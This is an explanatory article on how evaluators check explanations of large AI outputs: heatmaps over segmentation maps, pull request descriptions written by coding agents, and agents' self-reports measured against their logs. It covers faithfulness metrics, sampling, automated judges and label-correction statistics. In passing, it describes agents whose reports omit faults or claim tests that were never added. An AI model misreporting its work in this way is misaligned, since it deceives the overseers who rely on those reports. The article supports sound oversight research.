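# Evaluating explanations of AI outputs that are too large for people to check item by item

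## Explanations of large outputs and what it means to check them

An explanation of an AI output is any material that a system or its developers offer to show why the system produced the output or what the output contains. It may be a heatmap over a photograph, a paragraph about a change to a program, or the report an AI agent writes when it finishes a task. People read explanations largely to decide whether to accept the output. With a single prediction, such as whether a film review is positive, a reader can compare the explanation with the whole output. Many AI outputs now have hundreds or thousands of parts, and nobody has time to compare an explanation with all of them, so evaluators measure something quicker instead. They have to test how well that measurement predicts whether a person using the explanation will find the errors that matter.

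### Three large outputs

A segmentation map assigns a class, such as "road" or "dog", to every pixel of an image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each map contains 50,176 decisions. The usual explanation is an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each part of the input by its importance to an output. The paper explains one region at a time. For example, the heatmap for a dog shows how important each part of the image is to the model's average confidence that the dog's pixels show a dog.

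At one second per pixel, a person would need almost fourteen hours to check the labels of one such map. Annotators save time by drawing outlines around objects, but *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) still reports an average of more than 1.5 hours to label and check one street scene, and *MUSES* (2024), another driving dataset, reports between 3 hours and 8 hours 40 minutes. (Both use photographs far larger than 224 by 224, so a small map would take less time.) The heatmap is harder to check than the labels, even with unlimited time, because a person can see that a pixel belongs to a dog but can't see whether the model relied on it.

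The second case is a pull request, a proposed code change that someone submits for review with a title and a description. The output is the diff, which lists the lines added to and removed from the program, and the explanation is the description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that reviewers of agents' pull requests have to rely on the descriptions because they cannot see how the agent worked. A change that touches dozens of files is at the large end of the range. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found a median of 3 files and 90 lines in agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Sizes may be rising. DX reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request at a set of companies, including both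 human and AI work, grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026.

A programmer can read every line of a diff, and one of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* approves each line individually. Others said they could not keep this up because agents produce a lot of code, code by another author takes longer to understand, and the reviewer has to start again after each requested fix, since the agent may have changed other places too. The load also builds up across changes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had 500 open pull requests by mid-October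 2026, and that one account had opened twelve in under three hours.

The third case is an agent log, which records an AI agent's actions in order, with their results. The explanation is the agent's self-report, the final message describing its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

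Even a log of sixty entries can take a long time to read, because a single entry can hold an entire file or pages of test output. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives averages for much longer tasks, with around 1,300 logged events each. The reports averaged roughly 10,000 characters, and the full records averaged 570,000 to 710,000, about the length of a novel. Some claims also can't be checked by finding one entry. A reader can confirm a report's claim that the tests pass by finding the test run, but confirming that no test ever ran means going through the whole log.

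### Whether the output is right and whether the explanation is true

A reviewer needs to find out both whether the output is right and whether the explanation is true of the output or of the process behind it. An explanation can be accurate even though the output is wrong, as when a pull request correctly describes a new cache that serves outdated data. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that works as written but solves the wrong problem, and an accurate description would not fix that. An output can also be right when its explanation is false, as when a sound bug fix comes with a description of tests that nobody added.

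The three cases also differ in what a checker can compare the explanation with. Checkers can compare a description with the diff and a self-report with the log, which the surrounding software, not the agent, writes while the agent works. There is no such record for an attribution map, so evaluators have to alter the input and infer what the model depended on from how its output changes.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did or what its output depended on. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process, which suits heatmaps but leaves out most of what a pull request description is for. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. According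 to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to separate plausibility from faithfulness. If a convincing, faithful explanation is kept unchanged while the system it describes is replaced by one that decides differently, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer true. Low plausibility can also help people find faults, because a faithful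 explanation that clashes with intuition is evidence of a problem in the model, as Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*. For example, a faithful heatmap that credits the leash for the label "dog" looks wrong because the model is relying on the leash instead of the animal.

Auditing success is how often a person using the explanation accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Evaluations need to report the two rates separately. If 95 of 100 pull requests are sound, a reviewer who approves everything decides correctly 95% of the time but catches no defects.

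An invented example shows how far these properties can diverge. An agent completes 100 tasks, 80 correctly and 20 with a fault. Its reports on its own work are accurate and well written, but they are short and omit the details that contain the faults. Reviewers accept all 80 correct results and reject only 2 of the 20 faulty ones. A second agent has the same record. The content of its reports has no relation to what it did, but the prose happens to be clumsy whenever the work is faulty. The clumsy prose leads reviewers to reject 15 of the 20 faulty results while still accepting 72 of the 80 correct ones, so the unfaithful reports expose far more faults than the faithful ones.

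Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second pattern with a fictional heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. They argue that users would perform better with this heatmap, so good user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Auditing success can still be a goal of its own, but pursuing it alone is risky. Reviewers of the second agent rely on an accidental link between bad prose and bad work, and if a new version wrote well about its failures, they would have no way to detect those failures.

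### Substitutes for full checking

A proxy metric is an automatically computed score that evaluators use instead of measuring auditing success. A standard one for attribution maps is the deletion test, which hides the input parts an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. In the version Sakib and colleagues use, a program overwrites the top-ranked fifth of the pixels inside the target region with an average value and runs the model again. If the region's confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.54, the relative fall is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.40. A large fall suggests that the model needed those pixels. This reasoning assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind tests of this kind and decline to endorse. Proxy metrics also exist for text. For example, Gong and colleagues score a pull request partly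 by whether the kinds of file its description mentions appear in the diff.

Sampling means checking a few parts thoroughly and generalizing from them. If the sample is random, the evaluator can calculate a margin of error. Developers' own spot checks are looser. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from people who glance over method signatures or change summaries, and an evaluator can't calculate a margin of error for parts chosen because they looked informative. Random samples can also miss small but serious errors. For example, if a pedestrian covers 200 pixels of a 50,176-pixel map, a model that misses the pedestrian but labels everything else correctly is 99.6% accurate, and a random sample of 50 pixels will contain no part of the pedestrian about four times in five.

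An automated judge is a language model that rates an explanation or decides whether its claims are true. It can read a full log in the time a person needs to read a page, and evaluators can run it on every item. A simulated reader is a model that stands in for a person and tries to predict or reconstruct something from the explanation alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, for instance, gave a model only the self-report, asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, and scored the list against the log. They count it as a limitation that their model came from the same family as most of the agents under study, because language models are known to favor output from similar models.

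### Evaluation with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform a real task with the help of an explanation, and the experimenter measures how well they do. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or scientists use a visualization to correct segmentations of microscope images. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these experiments to include human explanations as a baseline.

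In human-grounded evaluation, people test explanations on a simplified task, so lay participants can replace scarce experts. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter that output. In a simpler design, participants see two explanations and choose the better one.

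Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations by a formal criterion, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the criterion, but they also accept it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. This category includes proxy metrics, as well as automated judges and simulated readers, even when their answers sound human.

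An application-grounded study of pull request descriptions would have maintainers decide whether to merge real changes, some with defects the experimenter knows about. A human-grounded study might ask students to guess from the description which files changed. Only designs in which people accept or reject outputs, such as the first, measure auditing success directly.

The choice of level also limits what a study can establish about faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette argue that real-task studies do not test faithfulness directly, but that forward simulation provides evidence about it, because participants can predict the model's behavior only if the explanation matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgment of explanations, because a person able to judge them would already understand the model and not need the explanation. These positions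 conflict less than they seem to, because forward simulation asks people for predictions that the experimenter can mark right or wrong, not for their opinion of the explanation.

### Testing a substitute

Evaluators can test a substitute by checking how closely it agrees with people on individual items, whether it ranks explanation methods in the same order as people's results do, and whether it predicts auditing success.

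To measure item-by-item agreement, people carefully label a sample, and the evaluator compares their labels with an automated judge's. In a hypothetical example, people check 100 claims from self-reports against the logs and find 20 false, and the judge then labels the same claims.

| | People: false | People: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: false | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Judge: true | 8 | 77 | 85 |
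| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flagged claims that are actually false, here 12 of 15, or 80%. Recall is the share of false claims that the judge flagged, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The judge and the people agree on 89 of the 100 claims, but this makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge that called every claim true would agree with the people on 80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the judge called 15% of claims false regardless of content, and people called 20% false, the two would agree on 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71 of them. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.62. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that calls everything true gets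 0. The full table is also worth reading because kappa does not show which kind of error is more common. This judge accepted eight false claims and rejected three true ones, so it is lenient toward the agent.

The reference labels also need checking. Gong and colleagues had two people label 600 pull requests and used kappa to measure how well the two agreed before testing their own score against the labels.

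Agreement in ranking matters when choosing between explanation methods. The usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 (one quantity falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no steady relation) to 1 (they rise together). Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values. If a deletion test ranks four heatmap methods A, B, C, D and users do best with B, then A, C and D, the Spearman correlation is 0.8. A metric can rank methods correctly and still fail the item-by-item test, for example by scoring every method too high by the same amount. In *endoExplain* (2026), a study of colonoscopy images, overlap with the lesion and a deletion test ranked the heatmap methods differently, so the two metrics cannot both match the order of how much the methods help a doctor.

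The most demanding test of a substitute is whether its scores predict auditing success. The evaluator records the scores along with people's decisions to accept or reject outputs, then checks whether higher-scoring explanations go with better decisions, both on correct outputs and on wrong ones. A substitute that agrees with human labels can still fail this test. For example, a judge might identify every false claim in a set of self-reports, but those claims might all concern trivia, such as the number of files edited, while the real defect is in a step the reports never mention.

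The result also depends on the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask researchers to name a specific use before testing a method. Their example is checking whether an image model relies on the player to detect a tennis racket. A metric that works for that use may fail for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a large grid of such results, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and users' measured performance in the cells. They expected it to be expensive because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

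## What proofs and calculations show about metrics and samples

Faithfulness metrics, samples, and automated judges whose mistakes are corrected with a few human labels all have some limits that follow from their definitions. An evaluator can work out these limits on paper before running an experiment.

### Metrics that pick different winners

Attributions, such as the values in a heatmap, assign a number to every feature of an input, while a rationale names only a subset of the features, often those with the highest numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three common ways to score them.

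Infidelity tests feature attributions. The evaluator hides various features and uses their attributions to predict how far the model's score should fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale, the set of features given as the explanation. Sufficiency is the model's score on the full input minus its score on the rationale alone. Lower is better, because a small difference means that the rationale was enough. Comprehensiveness is the full-input score minus the score after the evaluator removes only the rationale. Higher is better, because a large fall means that the model relied on those features. A deletion test on an image applies the same idea to pixels.

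The last two can conflict in a small invented model. Its score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if feature a or its duplicate b is present, plus 0.2 if c is present. An input with all three features scores 0.9.

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

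{a} ranks first on sufficiency and {c} ranks first on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct because the metrics measure different things. Suppose the score is a model's confidence that a photograph shows a dog, where a is a leash, b is the animal and c is grass. An auditor who suspects that the model mistakes leashes for dogs needs sufficiency, which shows that a leash alone scores 0.7. The leash's comprehensiveness is zero because the animal keeps the score up without it. That is the correct result for an auditor checking whether this particular prediction depended on the leash.

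Infidelity depends on which features the evaluator hides. Suppose one attribution gives features a, b and c the values 0, 0 and 0.2, and a second gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the evaluator hides one feature at a time, the model's score falls by 0, 0 and 0.2, so the first attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.06. If the evaluator tests all seven combinations of hidden features, the second attribution has the lower infidelity, 0.05 compared with 0.10, because it predicts the large fall when a and b are hidden together.

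Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching a feature on never lowers the score, so the result doesn't depend on a model that behaves strangely. Hiding the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, using the top two features of each as the rationale.

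| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner. The proof establishes that such reversals are possible, not how common they are in real models.

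Shanklin and colleagues consider the requirement of faithfulness incomplete, because a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on certain features or that those features are enough for it. They think the purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning applies, so they do not assume that one of the metrics must be the right one. They rewrite eight existing metrics as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. The setting sometimes helps with these choices. For example, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the official interpretation of the rule does not require any single method for selecting the reasons.

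### When one explanation can win on ten metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, seem to prove the opposite, that one explanation can be optimal under ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of the ten measure how well attributions correlate with falls in the score. The other six depend only on the order of the features, which the evaluator hides or restores one after another.

The theorem assumes that some explanation method achieves the highest possible correlation between a subset's total attribution and the fall in score from hiding that subset, for every input and every collection of subsets. If such a method exists, it is optimal on the first four metrics, and the order of its attributions is optimal on the other six. The proof uses the fact that, under this assumption, hiding a subset with a larger total attribution never lowers the score by less than hiding one with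 a smaller total.

No attribution can meet this condition in the three-feature model above. Hiding c lowers the score by 0.2 and hiding b does not lower it, so c needs a larger attribution than b. But hiding a and b together lowers the score by 0.6, while hiding a and c together lowers it by 0.2, so b needs a larger attribution than c. The four-feature model fails in the same way. Hiding feature 1 or 2 alone lowers the score more than hiding feature 3 or 4 alone, but hiding 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, while hiding 1 and 2 together lowers it by 14. The DeepFaith theorem therefore does not apply to either model, and the two results are compatible.

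The lists of metrics also differ. DeepFaith's ten metrics do not include sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and its version of infidelity is a correlation instead of a squared error. Doubling every attribution does not change the correlation but can greatly increase the squared error.

The premise holds if each feature adds a fixed, non-negative amount to the score regardless of the others. Attributions equal to those amounts then predict every fall in the score exactly, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree on the best rationale of a given size. Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse this independence assumption. It is doubtful for photographs, because neighboring pixels carry much of the same information and can substitute for each other, as a and b do.

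Guo and colleagues cannot compute the ideal explanation directly, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. The network had the best overall faithfulness scores across 12 tasks. However, its training rewarded the same kind of correlation, and its example explanations had passed a filter made of the same ten metrics. The scores are good evidence that the training worked, but not that the explanations help anyone find an error.

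### How large a sample has to be

An evaluator who reads part of an output instead of scoring its explanation needs to know how many items to read. If 2% of items contain a failure, the probability that n random items are all sound is 0.98ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 149, so a sample of 149 items has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The required sample size is almost the same for an output of 10,000 items as for one of 10 million. It depends far more on the failure rate, and at 0.2% the evaluator needs about 1,500 items.

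These figures assume that the reader recognizes every failure in the sample. If the failure rate is 2% and the reader notices only half of the failures, the reader needs 299 items, because he or she detects a failure in only 1% of them.

If a random sample of 300 items contains no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% a sample of that size would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. The output may still contain failures. In the earlier example, a random sample of 300 pixels would miss the pedestrian about 30% of the time.

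Sampling is weakest when a single item matters. The coding sessions described earlier had a median of 59 actions. If one action in a log of that length is critical, such as deleting a database, a reader who checks 10 actions at random has a 17% chance (10/59) of finding it, and would have to check 57 for a 95% chance. Even if five actions are critical, 10 random checks find at least one only 62% of the time. A random sample can show how often an agent's sessions go wrong, but it is a poor basis for approving a particular session.

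### Steps from the same log

The calculations above also assume that the items are independent, but steps from one agent log usually are not. An agent that misreads its task at the start may get the next thirty steps wrong for the same reason, so those steps should count as little more than one observation of failure.

Suppose an evaluator reads 20 logs of 50 steps each, and the correlation between the correctness of two steps in the same log is 0.1. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, is 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. Dividing the 1,000 steps by 5.9 gives an effective sample size of about 170. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this use of effective sample size to the statistician Kish. It also notes that panels of automated judges have a similar problem, because judges that make the same mistakes are equivalent to only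 a few independent votes.

Adding logs helps far more than reading further into the same ones. Taking five steps from each of 200 logs gives 1,000 steps, which are worth about 710 independent ones. With only 20 logs, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however long the logs are. But adding logs can take more reading, because a reader may need most of a log to understand five steps of it.

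Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample with no failures. If 300 sound steps come from six logs of 50, with the same correlation, they provide about as much evidence as 51 independent steps. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 6% instead of 1%.

### Choosing which items to read

In simple random sampling, every item has the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the items into groups and takes a random sample from each, so that even small groups are represented. In risk-based sampling, an item's chance of selection increases with its apparent risk, based on signs such as the part of the program it touches or an automated judge's risk rating.

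Suppose an organization has 1,000 pull requests, of which 100 change payment code and 900 are routine. Twenty of the payment changes and 18 of the routine ones are faulty, an overall rate of 3.8%, but the reviewers don't know this. The organization can carefully review 100 pull requests.

| Design | Payment changes reviewed | Routine changes reviewed | Faulty changes in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
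| Simple random | about 10 | about 90 | 3.8 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 10 | 90 | 3.8 |
| Risk-based | 50 | 50 | 11 |

The risk-based sample contains almost three times as many faults for the same work, but its raw failure rate, 11%, is also almost three times the rate in the whole collection. The evaluator corrects for this by weighting each reviewed item by one divided by its chance of selection. Each payment change had a 50/100 chance, so it counts as 2, and each routine change had a 50/900 chance, so it counts as 18. The sample contains 10 faulty payment changes and one faulty routine change, so the estimated total is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38 faults in 1,000, or 3.8%.

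In this case reweighting barely reduces precision, since the standard error of the estimated rate is between 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points for all three designs. It can reduce precision a lot when the risk score is poor. For example, a faulty item that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 faults. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of items that had no chance of selection.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) turns this into a guarantee for comparing two versions of a model. People label only items on which the versions disagree, and a judge can direct the labeling toward the most suspicious ones. The confidence interval stays valid as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected and the evaluator decides whether to label each item before seeing its label. Under these conditions, a stale, biased or even adversarial judge wastes labeling effort but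 does not make the interval invalid.

### Auditing explanations without seeing the model

An explanation of a hidden model is harder to audit by sampling than a diff or a log, because it is a claim about inputs the auditor may never see.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a company that discloses its model's decisions and explanations but not the model. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, such as job applications, each with the decision and a local explanation. A local explanation is a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region, for example "applicants with a degree and at least five years of experience get an interview." An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model on at least a fraction γ of the data in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of inputs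 that get bad explanations.

The critical quantity is locality (λ), the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. To test a rule, the auditor needs several sampled inputs inside the rule's region. If a region holds one input in a million, a million samples will include only one from it on average.

The paper proves a lower bound on the number of inputs an auditor needs. The auditor has two tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two. For every auditing procedure and every λ that meets the conditions below, there is a classifier and an explanation method with locality λ for which the procedure fails if it has too few inputs. With at most c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)) inputs, where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants, the auditor's estimate is outside the tolerances with probability at least one third. For small tolerances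 the exponent is close to 1, so the minimum amount of data grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

The theorem assumes that both tolerances are below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, and that λ is smaller than the square of the tolerance on the estimated share. The data must also be non-degenerate, which means that for any input, at least one feature, such as a precise body weight, has an exact value that other inputs match with probability zero.

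There is also an upper bound. One procedure works for every classifier and explainer with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerance on γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the share. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given for the first. If every region holds at least 1% of the data and both γ and ε₁ are 0.1, the second term alone is a million.

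The share of data that an accurate local explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features, or dimension, grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres, with a model that gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. Each explanation is a linear rule that applies within a ball-shaped region. For any point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the dimension. This limit is about one input in 20,000 at 10 dimensions and less than one in a billion at 20. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. The theorem applies to the spheres, not to photographs, but they argue that heatmaps are similarly local, since a heatmap for one image is unlikely to predict the model's behavior on almost any other natural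 image.

This is a worst-case result, so some explanation methods may be easier to audit. It also assumes that the auditor cannot run the model. Evaluators who can run it can create as many inputs as they like inside a region, which is roughly what a deletion test does. Even a successful audit would not be enough for trust, because explanations that match the model locally can still mislead in other ways.

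### Estimates that depend on repeated explanations

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, estimate faithfulness from the same kind of data. Their first measure, consistency, is how often two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. If a model labels one image "savanna" because it contains a zebra, other images with that explanation should get that label too. Their second measure has the same name as the metric above, sufficiency, but it measures whether every image that contains a zebra gets the label, including images with a different explanation.

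The estimator for consistency takes each sampled input, finds the other sampled inputs with the same explanation, and counts how many share its prediction. An explanation that appears only once contributes nothing, so the necessary sample grows with the number of distinct explanations. In one experiment, the explanations came from the decision trees being explained, so the true consistency was exactly 1. Very few samples gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 possible explanations, but for a tree with 2,048, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. The general guarantee for a typical error of 0.1 would require about 14 million samples, so worst-case formulas of this kind can greatly overstate how many samples a particular system needs.

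Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is unique, a perfectly faithful explainer and one with consistency and sufficiency of only 0.5 can produce identical explanations on every finite sample, so no amount of data is enough to tell them apart. Their experiments include a milder version of the problem. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is provably perfectly consistent, but its estimated consistency on census data was 0.02 because almost no two sets of attributions were identical. Rounding the attributions raised the estimate to 0.95, but the same rounding left it at zero on a chess dataset. Heatmaps over photographs are nearly always unique, so estimating their consistency and sufficiency would first require a way to treat similar heatmaps as the same explanation.

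### Auditing a model with honest explanations

The most hopeful results concern a different task, which is auditing a model using explanations that are assumed to be true. In *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), the auditor checks whether a particular feature, such as an applicant's sex, can ever change the prediction. Unlike the auditor in the previous framework, this one chooses which inputs to ask about and knows what type of model the company uses.

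An auditor can find out whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature by asking one question, if the company answers with a counterfactual, the closest input that would receive the opposite label. That input differs from the original in every feature with nonzero weight, so the auditor only has to check whether that feature changed. Without explanations, the number of questions needed to learn such a classifier grows with the number of features.

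For decision trees, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the prediction. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but the average audit took far fewer questions. On census data, auditing a tree with 1,158 nodes took about 10 questions, compared with 160 for random testing without explanations. On credit data, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 questions instead of 905.

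These savings depend on the company giving honest explanations. Yadav and colleagues also consider a company that gives correct predictions but false explanations. With anchors, explanations that give a region where the prediction should stay the same, the number of samples needed to verify an explanation's accuracy to within Δ grows as 1/Δ². With random testing that ignores explanations, the number grows only as 1/Δ. At Δ = 0.01, using anchors takes about 100 times as many samples, so an auditor who distrusts the company does better to ignore them.

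### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Running an automated judge on every item avoids sampling error but introduces the judge's errors. The prediction-powered estimate corrects for these by having people measure them on a random subset, then subtracting the average error from the judge's average score.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 claims from self-reports and marks 90% as true. People check a random 200 of the claims. On those 200, the judge marks 92% as true and people mark 80%. The judge is 12 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 12 = 78%. This is lower than the people's 80% because the judge marked a smaller share as true across all 10,000 claims than in the sample, which suggests that the 200 claims were slightly better than the rest.

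The gain in precision depends on how well the judge and the people agree on individual claims. Suppose the 200 labels look like this:

| | People: true | People: false |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: true | 156 | 28 |
| Judge: false | 4 | 12 |

The judge and the people agree on 84% of the claims. The people's labels alone give a 95% margin of error of 5.5 points, and the corrected estimate gives 5.3, so adding 10,000 judge ratings barely reduces the margin. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a refinement that applies only the fraction of the correction that minimizes the variance. Here that fraction is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 78.8% with a margin of 5.1 points.

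A second method calculates the share of claims that are false by multiplying the share the judge flags by the judge's precision, then dividing by its recall. In the previous section's example, the judge flagged 15% of claims as false, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. Of every 100 claims, 15 × 0.8 = 12 are correctly flagged. These are 60% of the false claims, so there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 false claims in all.

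This shortcut fails when the share of false claims changes, because precision changes with it. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids the problem by using specificity, the share of true claims that the judge accepts, here 77 of 80, or 96.25%. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it, the flagged rate is the sum of the false claims that the judge catches and the true claims that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

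true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

For the original batch this is again 0.1125 / 0.5625 = 20%. Now suppose the judge flags 9% of a new batch, with unchanged recall and specificity. The formula gives the correct rate, 9.3%. The shortcut with the old precision gives 12%, and a prediction-powered correction that reuses the old labels gives 14%, both too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) favors Rogan–Gladen because it is robust to such differences between the labeled data and the new data. But the formula still needs the judge's error rates to stay the same. If the new batch contains subtler falsehoods that the judge catches less often, the formula is wrong too, and people have to label some of the new batch.

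Small labeled sets also make the estimated rate uncertain. The 60% recall comes from only 20 false claims, so its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With that uncertainty alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 32%. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from labeled sets in their confidence intervals, and they reduce it by labeling more of whichever kind of item contributes most to it.

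False alarms matter most when failures are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the formula with a classifier that had 87.1% recall and 96.8% specificity. If such a classifier flagged 5% of items, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, so most of the flags would be false. The study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single items, which accounts for the clustering of items within papers.

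The correction becomes unreliable when a judge barely distinguishes true from false. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in either change the estimate greatly. If a judge raises no false alarms, the formula reduces to the flagged rate divided by recall, so a judge with 20% recall that flags 2% of items gives an estimated true rate of 10%. But *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that if the judge flags nothing, nobody can put any bound on the true rate without independent human data.

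### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on all methods that combine judge ratings with human labels to produce an unbiased estimate. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge ratings are available. The reduction depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge ratings, each human label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, and ρ² is at most one half for such a judge.

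Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time. A judge catches all 10 errors in every 100 outputs but also rejects 10 correct outputs, so it is also right 90% of the time. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, ρ², is then 0.44, and a study that needed 100 human labels needs only 56 if it also uses the judge. A judge that accepts everything is just as accurate but saves no labels, because its verdicts are uncorrelated with the errors. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with human labels at a rate of r can overestimate or underestimate the agent's accuracy by up to 1 − r.

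The experiments used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Savings of more than twofold were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This matters for agents' self-reports because evaluators most want help with the newest agents, which may be better than any available judge.

Later work turns the limit into planning rules. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that if a study would need n human labels without a judge, adding one cannot reduce the requirement below n(1 − ρ²). If a study needs 200 labels and ρ² is 0.7, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the requirement to 65, and unlimited ratings would reduce it only to 60. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which a set of human labels provides as much information as about one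 and a half times as many labels would without a judge. The judge in the example with 200 labeled claims has a ρ² of only 0.16.

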